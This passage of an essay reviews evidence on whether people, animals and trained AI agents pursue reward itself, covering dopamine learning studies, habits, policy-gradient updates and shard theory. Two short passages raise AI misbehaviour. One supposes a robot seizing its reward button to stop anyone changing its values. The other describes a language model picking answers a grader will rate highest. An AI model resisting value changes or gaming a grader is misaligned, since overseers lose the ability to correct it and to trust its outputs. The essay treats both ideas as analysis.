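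- *A better mood.* Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that concern makes people sad, and that they help to cheer themselves up. They told some participants that a drug had temporarily fixed their mood, and found that these people helped less. Batson's group replied with a study in which participants expected to watch a cheerful film, which would improve their mood whether they helped or not. Those who felt concern still helped.
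- *Pleasure at the other person's recovery.* If this were the goal, people should help less when they will never hear how things turned out. Batson and colleagues found that people who felt concern did not.

Cialdini's study is the best evidence for the hedonist here, although the drug story may have distracted people from Elaine's situation, as Batson's supporters have argued. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a much larger online study and published their plan before collecting the data. They found that participants' concern for a distressed stranger predicted how supportive a message they wrote, while their own distress did not.

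The evidence therefore favours the view that some people sometimes help for another person's sake. It can't rule out every hedonistic explanation, because a hedonist can always suggest another internal reward or a combination of several. But the hedonistic explanations that were tested predicted when people would stop helping, and most of those predictions failed.

### Noise, reference points and the cost of thinking

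Many economists and psychologists respond to such results by revising their account of what people maximize instead of giving up maximization. These revisions are useful if they predict something new.

Random-utility models assume that people choose the option they like best, but that their tastes vary from one choice to the next. These models imply the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues tested, which most participants' choices satisfied. They also imply that adding an option can't make an existing one more popular, since any option that is best in a larger set is also best in a smaller set that contains it. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found in 1982 that adding an option can make an existing one more popular. Suppose people are choosing between a cheap café and a good but expensive one. If we add a third café that is as expensive as the good one but not as good, few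 people choose it, but more people choose the good one. Random utility also can't explain most of the reversals that Loomes and Pogrebna found. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, reduced the number of reversals by asking people for an equally good chance of winning instead of an equally good sum of money. Varying tastes could explain the reversals that remained, but not why changing the question reduced their number.

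Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person already has. In their 1992 version, a typical person values a gain of x dollars at x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars at −2.25 × x^0.88. A gain of $150 counts for about 82 and a loss of $100 for about −129, so the person turns down a coin toss between them, even though it pays $25 on average. People also give too much weight to small probabilities.

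Prospect theory predicts that people's choices depend on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. Only 22 percent chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. A large replication of the theory's original 1979 experiments, conducted in 19 countries and published in 2020, found most of the same patterns, though many were weaker.

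Prospect theory thus describes people's choices well, but it drops the assumption that people rank outcomes the same way however the outcomes are described. It also becomes hard to test if its defenders pick the reference point after seeing what people chose. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that the reference point is what people recently expected to happen. Experimenters can change those expectations directly, and tests of this proposal have had mixed results.

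Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often look through their options until they find one that is good enough, which he called satisficing, instead of maximizing. If someone takes the first flat they see for under $1,500 a month, their choice depends on the order in which they see the flats, and a better one later in the list doesn't affect it. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested this in 2011 by asking people to pick the largest of many sums written out in words, and recording their provisional choices as they searched. Most participants seemed to search one option at a time and stop when they found one above a certain value. If the experiment had recorded only their final choices, this would have looked like random error.

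Resource-rational analysis puts satisficing back into a theory of maximization. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who have developed this approach, assume that people use the way of thinking that maximizes

expected utility of the resulting action − expected cost of the thinking.

Stopping at a good enough flat can be optimal if viewing another would take more time and effort than the likely improvement is worth. But we could explain any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much effort. In an experiment published in 2018, Lieder and colleagues therefore varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. They asked people to make estimates starting from a given number. As the approach had predicted, the estimates stayed closer to that number when the penalty for time was high and moved further from it when the penalty for errors was high.

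If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right that people start from the amount they could win and adjust too little, the same reasoning implies that higher stakes should make people adjust more and reverse their preferences less often. Grether and Plott's participants reversed at least as often when they played for real money. A defender would therefore have to argue that the stakes were too small to be worth the extra thought, and predict how large they would need to be.

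## Evidence from animal learning and the brain

Choices alone rarely show how someone arrived at them. A person who keeps ordering pizza may be comparing stored values, following a habit or working out each time what they feel like eating. Researchers can separate these possibilities better in animals, because they can change what an animal needs and record or disrupt particular cells in its brain.

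### Temporal-difference learning

To learn which situations are promising, an agent could wait until the end of a task and compare the return it got with the return it had predicted. But it would then have to remember every state it had passed through. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, avoids this by comparing each prediction with the next one. The prediction error at step t is

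δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V(s_t) and V(s_{t+1}) are the returns that the agent predicts from its current state and from the next one. If the error is positive, things are going better than predicted, and the algorithm raises V(s_t) by a fraction of the error. If it is negative, the algorithm lowers V(s_t).

Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, and a monkey gets a drop of juice a second later. Neuroscientists usually call the juice a reward, but in the formula the reward is a number, here 1. Let γ also be 1, and let each error change the prediction by half the error. Since nothing predicts the light, the prediction just before it stays at 0.

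| Trial | Prediction once the light is on | Error at the light | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Juice then withheld | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The error therefore moves from the juice to the light as the monkey learns. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative at the moment the juice was due.

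### Prediction errors and dopamine

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much the same pattern. In one task, a monkey got juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing fell below its normal rate exactly when the juice should have come.

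Later experiments tested whether these bursts cause learning. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, rats learn little about the sound because they already expect the food. In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used a similar design but activated rats' dopamine neurons when the expected sugar arrived. These rats did learn about the added cue.

This is good evidence for the training claim, but it doesn't settle the motive claim. A teaching signal can strengthen connections in the brain whether or not the animal represents the signal or cares about it. Shard theory, an account of how values form in people and AI systems, relies on this distinction. The monkey can't be seeking only the bursts from the juice, because it keeps reaching for the lever after the juice has stopped producing them. It might be seeking the juice or whatever value its brain assigns to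 the juice, and the recordings fit both.

Dopamine also seems to help animals learn about more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues and, later, reward. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, presented a cue after a reward instead of before it, and found that inhibiting dopamine neurons between the two prevented animals from forming the usual associations. They conclude that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal. If so, reward drives only part of the learning that depends on dopamine.

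### A rival account of the dopamine signal

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) challenges the prediction-error account itself. It proposes that animals learn mostly by looking back. When something important happens, such as food arriving, the animal checks whether a cue came before it more often than chance would explain. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

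The two accounts usually predict similar dopamine signals, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in mice where the predictions differ. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random, about every 12 seconds. On the prediction-error account, the dopamine response should start high and fall slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting, but it rose. In another test, they lengthened the delay between a cue and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The response to the cue should have shrunk, because a later reward counts for less, but it did not change significantly, even though the mice's licking showed that they had learned the new delay.

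Defenders of temporal-difference learning can reply that these tests depend on assumptions about how a mouse divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues accept that they can't rule out every possible set of states, but argue that being free to choose any set makes the theory unfalsifiable. Describing an agent as maximizing reward raises a similar problem if the reward may depend on the agent's whole history.

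*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025) defends the older theory. Mice learned that a cue predicted a reward, and then received extra rewards between trials. Their dopamine response to the original cue fell if the extra rewards came without a cue, but not if a different cue preceded them. The study found that temporal-difference models could explain this result, given a suitable representation of the time between trials, but the model of Jeong and colleagues could not. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) argues in response that mice may treat two cues for the same reward as equivalent. Every reward would then still follow a cue, which would protect the original association.

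A further result favours the rival account. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of mice to associate a tone with sugar, leaving 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 seconds for the other. The first group took 94 trials on average to learn and the second took 8.8, so both needed about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after about a tenth as many trials in the second group. The model of Jeong and colleagues predicts that learning per trial will rise in proportion to the time between rewards. Temporal-difference models don't predict this, though they can fit the results by using a different learning rate for each group.

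The two accounts disagree about which algorithm the brain uses, but in both, rewards drive much of an animal's learning. The claim about training therefore doesn't depend on which account is right. However, citing dopamine as proof that brains run the standard reinforcement learning algorithm overstates the evidence.

### Outcome devaluation

An animal might press a lever because it wants the food that pressing produces, or only because past food strengthened the habit of pressing. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that distinguishes these explanations. Rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet, and received another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones, so that each group became averse to one kind. Finally, they let the rats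 press the lever again, but delivered no pellets.

The pellets had to be withheld in this last stage because a rat that still received the unwanted food could gradually learn from experience to stop pressing. With no pellets delivered, a rat that presses less must be combining its knowledge that pressing brings these pellets with its knowledge that it no longer wants them. Rats that had become averse to the earned pellets did press less than the others, so they had been pressing to get that food.

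Adams reported in 1982 that practice changes how rats respond when a food loses its appeal. Rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever then pressed it less, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing at about the usual rate. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

The habitual rats are a clear counterexample to the motive claim. Reward had trained them to press, but they were no longer pressing for anything they wanted. The goal-directed rats are harder to classify. They may have been pursuing pellets for their own sake, or choosing whichever action they predicted would bring the most reward, with pellets now providing little of it.

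Results in people are less consistent. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while people with three days of training did not. But in 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues published five experiments in which longer training had failed to produce habits. Four laboratories then tested the effect together, following a plan they had registered in advance, and reported in 2022 that more training had no significant effect overall. An analysis they had not planned suggested that the effect depends on how stressed people are.

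Despite these failures, people may have habits that they override when they have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having people practise pressing particular keys for particular symbols, then changing some of the pairings. People who had practised for several days often pressed the old key when they had to respond very quickly, but usually pressed the right one when they had more time.

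Habits also appear outside the laboratory. In a 2011 study by David Neal and colleagues, people who often ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much week-old popcorn there as fresh popcorn, although they disliked the stale popcorn. In a meeting room, they ate less of the stale popcorn. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues from evidence in several fields that a familiar context can trigger a habit without any goal. Some psychologists think instead that apparent habits still depend on goals that people don't notice.

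### Wanting, liking and self-stimulation

Even when an animal pursues an outcome, it may not be pursuing pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that, without dopamine, still enjoyed sugar but would not seek it.

In 2003, Susana Peciña and colleagues reported the opposite pattern in mice with a mutation that caused unusually high dopamine levels. These mice ran to a sweet food more readily than ordinary mice, but their facial expressions did not show greater enjoyment of a sweet taste.

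An animal's wanting can also change faster than a value learned from experience could. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, they would get a squirt of unpleasantly strong salt solution in the mouth, and they began to avoid the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them crave salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt in that state. A value learned only from past experience of the lever would still have been negative, so the rats' brains must have combined what the lever predicted with their new need for salt.

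In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to send a weak current into their own brains. This began the best-known case of animals apparently working for reward itself. *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* reports that rats in such experiments pressed up to 2,000 times an hour and continued until they were exhausted. Schultz and colleagues report that rats often choose the stimulation over food and sex. This resembles an agent that pursues the reward signal instead of the things that normally produce it.

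However, the current may strengthen whatever the rat has just done, so each press would make another more likely even if the rat did not know what pressing would bring. Frantic pressing also does not show that the rat enjoys the current, since stimulation could produce wanting without liking.

The effect of stimulation also depends on its strength. In 2024, Samuel Millard and colleagues reported experiments that let rats stimulate their own dopamine neurons. At 20 pulses per second, which is close to a natural prediction error, the rats did not keep working once each stimulation took more than one press. At 50 pulses per second they worked hard, and other tests showed that they represented the stimulation as a specific outcome. So an animal can come to pursue its own reward signal if someone gives it access to an unusually strong one. But the result at 20 pulses suggests that the natural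 signal can drive learning without animals seeking it.

### Learning actions without values

If habits don't depend on what an animal currently wants, they may not depend on stored values at all. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig developed this idea in *Habits without Values* (2019). In their model, a habit grows stronger each time the animal repeats an action in the same situation:

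new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength),

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The strengths of the other actions shrink towards 0. If α is 0.1, a new habit has a strength of 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.99 after fifty. The formula contains no reward. A separate goal-directed system learns which actions pay off, and so influences which actions the animal repeats. The model therefore explains why Adams's rats stopped responding to the loss of the food's appeal only after long training. In a related chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that earlier psychologists, including William James, also thought that habits form through repetition.

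Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal in mice that could do this. The mice heard mostly high or mostly low tones, and had to go to a port on the left or right depending on which they heard. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine rose when the mice turned towards one side. This response shrank as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound, and grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced a familiar sound. Rewarding the mice with a larger or smaller drink than expected did not significantly change the response. The signal therefore seems to measure how unexpected an action is, rather than a reward.

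When the researchers triggered dopamine release in this region as the mice chose a side, the mice became more likely to choose that side in later trials with similar sounds. But they showed no preference for a place where they received the same stimulation, so the signal strengthened a behaviour without being something the mice sought.

This is a problem for a strict version of the training claim, in which only reward strengthens behaviour, but not for the weaker claim that reward gives learning its direction. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a learner that had only the repetition signal, and it never learned the task because it kept repeating its initial random choices. A learner with both signals did better than one with the reward signal alone. The habits that repetition preserves therefore mostly began as actions the animal took for reward.

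### Does the brain compare values?

*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) extends the criticism from habits to deliberate choice. Many neuroscientists think the brain assigns each option a value on a common scale and compares the values. They often locate these values in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Hayden and Niv accept that people can calculate values this way, but doubt that they usually do.

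One of their arguments is that an agent can learn to maximize reward without storing the value of each action. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An algorithm that directly adjusts its tendencies to act may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always picks the third action, which is one of the two best, but its tendencies don't reflect that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

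People sometimes behave as if they had learned this way. In a 2015 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. When they later chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones, they tended to choose the punishing one, even though the rewarding one was worth more. Hayden and Niv attribute this to participants having learned to pick one option and avoid the other, without learning what either was worth.

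Brain recordings are also ambiguous. In an early study of monkeys, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. These responses seem to track preference more than value on a fixed scale. Neurons that seem to encode value may also be responding to attention, planned movements or the identity of a particular juice. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value, two new cues that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce the same response as one cue for 0.2 ml. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

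Defenders of stored values have several good replies:

- *Different goods, same response.* Researchers offered monkeys bundles of two juices in varying amounts. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded similarly to bundles that a monkey liked equally, even though the amounts differed, according to Wolfram Schultz's website's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*. This is awkward for the suggestion that these neurons only identify a particular juice.
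- *Utility in dopamine signals.* *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compares an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml of juice with an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml. Both average 0.65 ml, but the animals' choices implied different expected utilities. A temporal-difference model that learned from the recorded dopamine responses ranked the two gambles as the choices did.
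- *Changing choices directly.* *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites experiments in which electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex altered choices, as evidence that the values encoded there help to cause them.

Critics respond that animals can often make choices without the orbitofrontal cortex. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that it isn't necessary for simple choices between options whose values an animal has directly experienced. They think it represents the structure of a task more generally. But *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) describes the results of disabling the region as conflicting, and lists several other regions that also represent value. Disabling one region therefore can't show that the brain doesn't use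 values. The evidence is probably strongest for a mixed view, in which brains sometimes compare values and sometimes rely on learned tendencies or simple rules.

### Goals that determine what counts as reward

Most experiments on value ask people to choose the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the task. In *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated the two by sometimes asking people to choose the worst option. People's choices and brain activity then depended mainly on how well an option fitted the current goal. The researchers also found separate signals of expected reward, so the brain seems to track both. Earlier researchers may therefore have mistaken signals of goal fit for signals of reward.

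Goals can also determine what people learn from. In a 2022 study, Samuel McDougle and colleagues had people learn by trial and error, sometimes from points and sometimes from unfamiliar abstract images. Participants knew only that one image signified success and another did not. The images had no value outside the task, yet people learned from them, and the images that signified success produced reward-like signals in brain regions associated with dopamine.

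Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that people generate such signals even when an experimenter supplies ordinary rewards. Winning $1 seems better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. In their model, a person's total reward combines the money with an internal reward for reaching a goal, which here is getting the better of the two outcomes. Across seven studies, the model explained people's choices at least as well as a leading alternative, in which the brain rescales each outcome according to the range of possible outcomes. The same idea offers another explanation of Palminteri's result, since avoiding a punishment counts as reaching one's goal and missing a reward does not.

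In McDougle's experiment, people first adopted a goal, and an image became rewarding because it met that goal. The standard account has the opposite order, in which the environment or the body supplies the reward, the agent learns which outcomes lead to it, and those outcomes become its goals. So the reward the image produced can't explain why people wanted it. This result fits Schroeder's theory, in which a person's desires determine what counts as a reward for them.

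A defender of reward maximization can argue that participants may have adopted the experimenter's goal because they were paid, or because a lifetime of approval had taught them to follow instructions. That may well be true, but it explains only where the goal came from. To support the motive claim, the defender would need to show that people drop the goal once payment or approval no longer depends on it, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less once they no longer wanted the pellets.

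## How reinforcement learning shapes a policy, and the case for shards

Neuroscientists must infer what reward does in a brain from recordings and behaviour, but we can read an artificial agent's learning rule directly. For language models, the rule is usually a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the agent's tendencies to act without needing to store the value of each action.

### One policy-gradient update

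Suppose an agent chooses between pizza and soup. Its policy gives each dish a score and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(pizza) = e^(pizza score) / (e^(pizza score) + e^(soup score)).

Both scores start at 0, so each dish has a probability of 0.5. The agent happens to pick pizza and gets a reward of 1. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, then makes two changes:

change in pizza score = step size × reward × (1 − P(pizza))

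change in soup score = −step size × reward × P(soup).

With a step size of 0.1, the pizza score rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and the soup score falls by 0.05. The probability of pizza becomes 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.525. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.55, a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 0.475.

Reward therefore scales the update, and its sign sets the direction. The policy doesn't have to represent reward. Here it consists of two scores, one for pizza and one for soup, and neither is a prediction of reward or a desire for it. If we switch off the rewards and the learning, the agent will keep choosing pizza 52.5 percent of the time.

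Real policies are neural networks, whose scores depend on a very large number of weights shared across situations. The algorithm changes each weight according to how much it affected the probability of the chosen action. This way of working out what was responsible for a reward is called credit assignment. Because the weights are shared, a reward for choosing pizza in one restaurant can make the agent more likely to choose it in another.

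Most systems also subtract a baseline, roughly the reward the agent usually gets in that situation. A reward of 1 therefore makes an action more likely if the agent usually gets 0, changes nothing if it usually gets 1, and makes the action less likely if it usually gets 2.

Defenders of the reward-maximization description can point out that these updates do, on average, increase expected reward. Say pizza brings a reward of 1 and soup brings nothing. The agent picks pizza half the time, and the pizza score rises by 0.05 each time it does, so the average rise is 0.025. Multiplying the slope of expected reward with respect to the pizza score (0.25) by the step size gives the same number. Maximizing expected reward therefore accurately describes how the algorithm changes the policy, but it leaves open what the policy does when it picks a dish.

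### Turner's three claims

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. For example, it would choose the trainer's button press over the pizza. This definition is slightly broader than the motive claim, because such an agent need not represent reward. The essay defends three claims about reward optimizers, some with stronger evidence than others.

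The most secure claim is that a trained agent need not, by definition, aim at reward. The two-score policy establishes this. A common objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it must produce agents that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it did not produce animals that aim to do so. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. This argument is sound, but it shows only that other motives are possible, not that they are more likely.

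Another claim is that we should think of reward functions as schedules for strengthening behaviour, and that they usually don't express how good outcomes are. Engineers sometimes reward an agent for intermediate steps, such as moving towards a pizza, to speed up learning, not because they value the steps themselves. However, theorems guarantee that certain algorithms will find the policy with the highest return, which suggests that the reward function does specify the final goal. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of how promising each state is and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1,000 that is 100 steps away still adds about 366 to the value of the current state.

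Turner objects that if such guarantees applied to people, learning would force them to cross the world for cocaine, since the drug is extremely rewarding. The guarantees don't apply because they require the learner to consider or try every option, and a real-world agent that tried everything once would soon die. This is a good reason to doubt that a trained agent's goals will match its reward function. But designers generally choose rewards because they want the rewarded results, so a reward function can still express the designer's goal even if the agent learns a different one.

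The boldest claim is that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward above everything else. Turner's main argument is that reward strengthens the thoughts an agent was having before the reward arrived. Someone on the way to eat pizza with friends may be thinking that it will be fun to see them, or that the restaurant is nearby. When the taste of the pizza triggers reward in the brain, credit assignment strengthens those thoughts. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them, such as the thought of how rewarding the pizza would be. Turner accepts that people who often think this way may come to care about reward for its own sake.

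A second argument applies to agents that already have other values. Suppose a robot that learned to put away trash discovers a button that delivers reward. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press again and neglect the trash. If it cares about putting away trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, who developed many of these ideas with Turner, added that the robot might still want to control the button, to stop anyone from using it to change its values. A robot that seizes its reward button is therefore not necessarily pursuing reward.

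This forecast depends on which thoughts occur during training, and we can't determine those from the learning rule. Turner asks why anyone should expect an agent that puts away trash in a blue room to start pursuing reward, when nobody expects it to start pursuing blue walls. A fairly good answer is that blue walls accompany reward only in that room, while the aim of getting reward is useful in every task the agent trains on. Turner grants that training on a wide variety of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, while each specialized habit grows stronger only in its own task.

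### From a reward to a shard

If agents don't learn to want reward, we need some other account of what they learn. Pope and Turner proposed shard theory, which, as AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, describes it, focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of a friendship. The theory explains it in four steps:

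1. *Reward event.* You see a friend smile, and your brain's reward circuitry responds.
2. *Credit assignment.* Your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit your friend or to tell a joke.
3. *Contextual influence.* The next time your friend is nearby, similar thoughts come more easily and push you towards spending time together. This influence is a shard.
4. *Bargaining.* Other shards may be active too, such as one for finishing your work. Each favours some plans over others, and what you do depends on how they combine.

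A shard can start out very simple. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022) describes a baby who moves more or less at random until a lollipop lands on its tongue. The sugar sets off the baby's innate reward circuitry. The circuitry can't recognize a lollipop, so it strengthens whatever new activity occurred in the brain in the last half minute or so. That includes reaching for a bright red disc, but also some pointless twitches. Reaching grows stronger because it keeps leading to sugar, which the twitches mostly don't. If crying then brings a lollipop within reach, crying and reaching join into a longer routine.

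On this account, genes supply crude rewards for things like sweetness, and people learn most of their values from these rewards. A child who has enjoyed many afternoons with friends comes to want to see friends, but not as a means to reward. The reply to hedonists about past pleasures relied on the same distinction. The theory also fits the experiment in which cinema-goers ate stale popcorn out of habit.

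As people grow up, some of their shards begin to take the future into account. Udell compares these shards to parties in a negotiation. For example, a student who dislikes their own selfish streak might turn down an offer from a prestigious law school because they expect corporate law to reward selfishness repeatedly until it dominates. The student's other shards are still strong enough to prevent this. Udell suggests that moral philosophy may be a similar negotiation, in which people look for a single rule that satisfies each of their intuitions in the cases that intuition covers. The negotiation doesn't determine what the rule will imply in cases that no intuition covers.

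Neuroscientists have described competition of this kind in much simpler animals. In *The Hungry Brain* (2017), Stephan Guyenet explains how a lamprey, a parasitic fish, decides what to do. Separate brain regions handle tracking prey, fleeing predators and other behaviours. Each sends a signal to the striatum, which releases only the behaviour with the strongest signal. This makes it more plausible that influences compete for control in human brains too, but it doesn't show that past reward created those influences, since many of a lamprey's behaviours are probably innate.

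### Where shard theory and expected utility disagree

The law student's decision is fairly easy to explain even if people maximize a fixed utility function, though Udell argues that it would then be mysterious. A student who cares about other people has good reason to avoid becoming someone who doesn't, whether those cares take the form of shards or of a utility function. Udell's other example, that most people avoid heroin even though they know how strongly it would activate their reward circuitry, can be explained the same way. It is a problem for the idea that people pursue reward itself, although even a reward maximizer might worry about the later misery of addiction.

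Another of Udell's examples distinguishes the theories better. Some people carefully avoid bars for weeks but drink heavily once they are in one. According to shard theory, several shards together steer the drinker away from anything that would activate the alcohol shard, but that shard controls the drinker's behavior if it becomes active anyway. Someone with a single stable ranking of drinking and not drinking could walk into the bar and order water, so they would have no reason to take a longer route home to avoid it. Shard theory predicts that people will sometimes give something up to keep an option out of reach.

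Economic models of temptation also predict this. In a well-known one that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001, people may prefer a smaller set of options because resisting temptation takes effort. Shard theory adds a claim about where the temptation comes from. It predicts that two people who like alcohol equally will respond to different cues if one has mostly drunk in bars and the other at home, and that new experiences will change those cues. An expected-utility model can include a preference that depends on the surroundings, but expected utility theory doesn't predict which surroundings will matter.

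Expected-utility theory takes preferences as given, whereas shard theory tries to explain how training produces them. It predicts that a simple learner will pick up many rough stand-ins for reward, each active in the situations where it used to lead to reward, instead of one goal that the learner pursues everywhere.

### Agents that plan for reward

The most direct objection to Turner's argument is that some agents do choose their actions by predicting reward. AIXI, the idealized agent on which the AIXIjs demonstration is based, considers every computable explanation of its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI is a reward maximizer but doubts that training produces anything like it. A note added in 2023 restricts the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods.

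The restriction leaves out some real systems, such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns to predict rewards and searches for moves with good predicted results. A planner like this fits the motive claim much better than the two-score policy does, but it still pursues what it *predicts* will be rewarding. If it has learned to predict reward from the pizza and not from the button press, it will go for the pizza until experience corrects the prediction.

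Language models blur the distinction further. Turner's restricted argument applies to them because developers train them with policy-gradient methods. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can consider several answers, predict how a grader would judge each one, and pick the one it expects to be rated highest. This amounts to planning for reward, even though the algorithm that trained the model is model-free.

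People sometimes aim at reward too. Turner suspects that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. The reply is that such motives are real but secondary, because people learned to care about other things first. Consistent with this, most people refused Nozick's experience machine, though they gave mixed reasons.

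### Heritable values

Shard theory assumes that the brain learns most of its circuits from scratch. Pope and Turner argue that genes can't directly make people afraid of death, for example, because the concept of death doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain. Critics reply that genes clearly influence values. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and found that genetic differences accounted for an average of about 49 percent of the variation. Researchers have also reported substantial heritability for political and religious values.

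Turner answers that a trait can be heritable without being built in. Mathematical ability is heritable, although our ancestors did no algebra and so could not have evolved specifically to do it. Genes could influence how quickly a region of the brain learns or how strongly it responds to a smile, and different values could then develop from similar experiences. The reply is fair because heritability measures how much genes explain the differences between people, without identifying the mechanism.

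The twin studies still limit what the theory can explain. For many traits, growing up in the same family has little effect on how alike people are, although siblings presumably get many of the same rewards from the same parents. A defender of the theory can point to rewards that siblings don't share, such as those from friends and teachers, but would then need to measure these rewards and show that they predict people's values better than genes do.

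### Reflection and coherence

Shards might also be only a stage in an agent's development. People notice conflicts between their values and try to resolve them, and a more capable agent might resolve them thoroughly. Udell accepts that, if shards negotiated perfectly, the result would resemble maximizing a utility function that blended them. Some values may also survive this process better than others. Someone who could edit their own mind might keep an ambition to do good or become wealthy, but delete their taste for rich food.

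This is a serious objection to using shard theory to predict how very capable systems will behave, but it gives much less support to the claim that they will pursue reward. A blend of concerns for friends, fairness and pizza would be coherent without including reward, and an agent with those concerns would have the same reason as the trash-collecting robot to avoid losing them through training. Reflection could therefore make the as-if claim more informative while leaving the motive claim false.

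### Can anything refute shard theory?

If someone leaves a party early, we can credit a shard for sleep, and if they stay late, we can credit a shard for company. Shards invented after the fact are as uninformative as a reward for spinning in circles. As with rewards, a researcher has to say in advance what experiences would create a shard, what would activate it and what the agent would then do. Udell says the theory aims to predict specific values from a given schedule of rewards, but calls it a research programme whose work is still to be done and expects it will probably fail.

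Udell also notes that adults are better than children at recognizing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and without any new punishment. Udell thinks this might refute the theory, because if crude, inborn circuitry assigns credit, it shouldn't get better at it as people understand more. Udell suggests that shards may learn to influence what the brain rehearses, and so strengthen themselves or weaken competing shards, but admits that this explanation is incomplete. The dopamine experiments raise a related difficulty because they found teaching signals for neutral cues and repeated actions, which a theory of values based on reward alone would leave out.

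### Turner's revision

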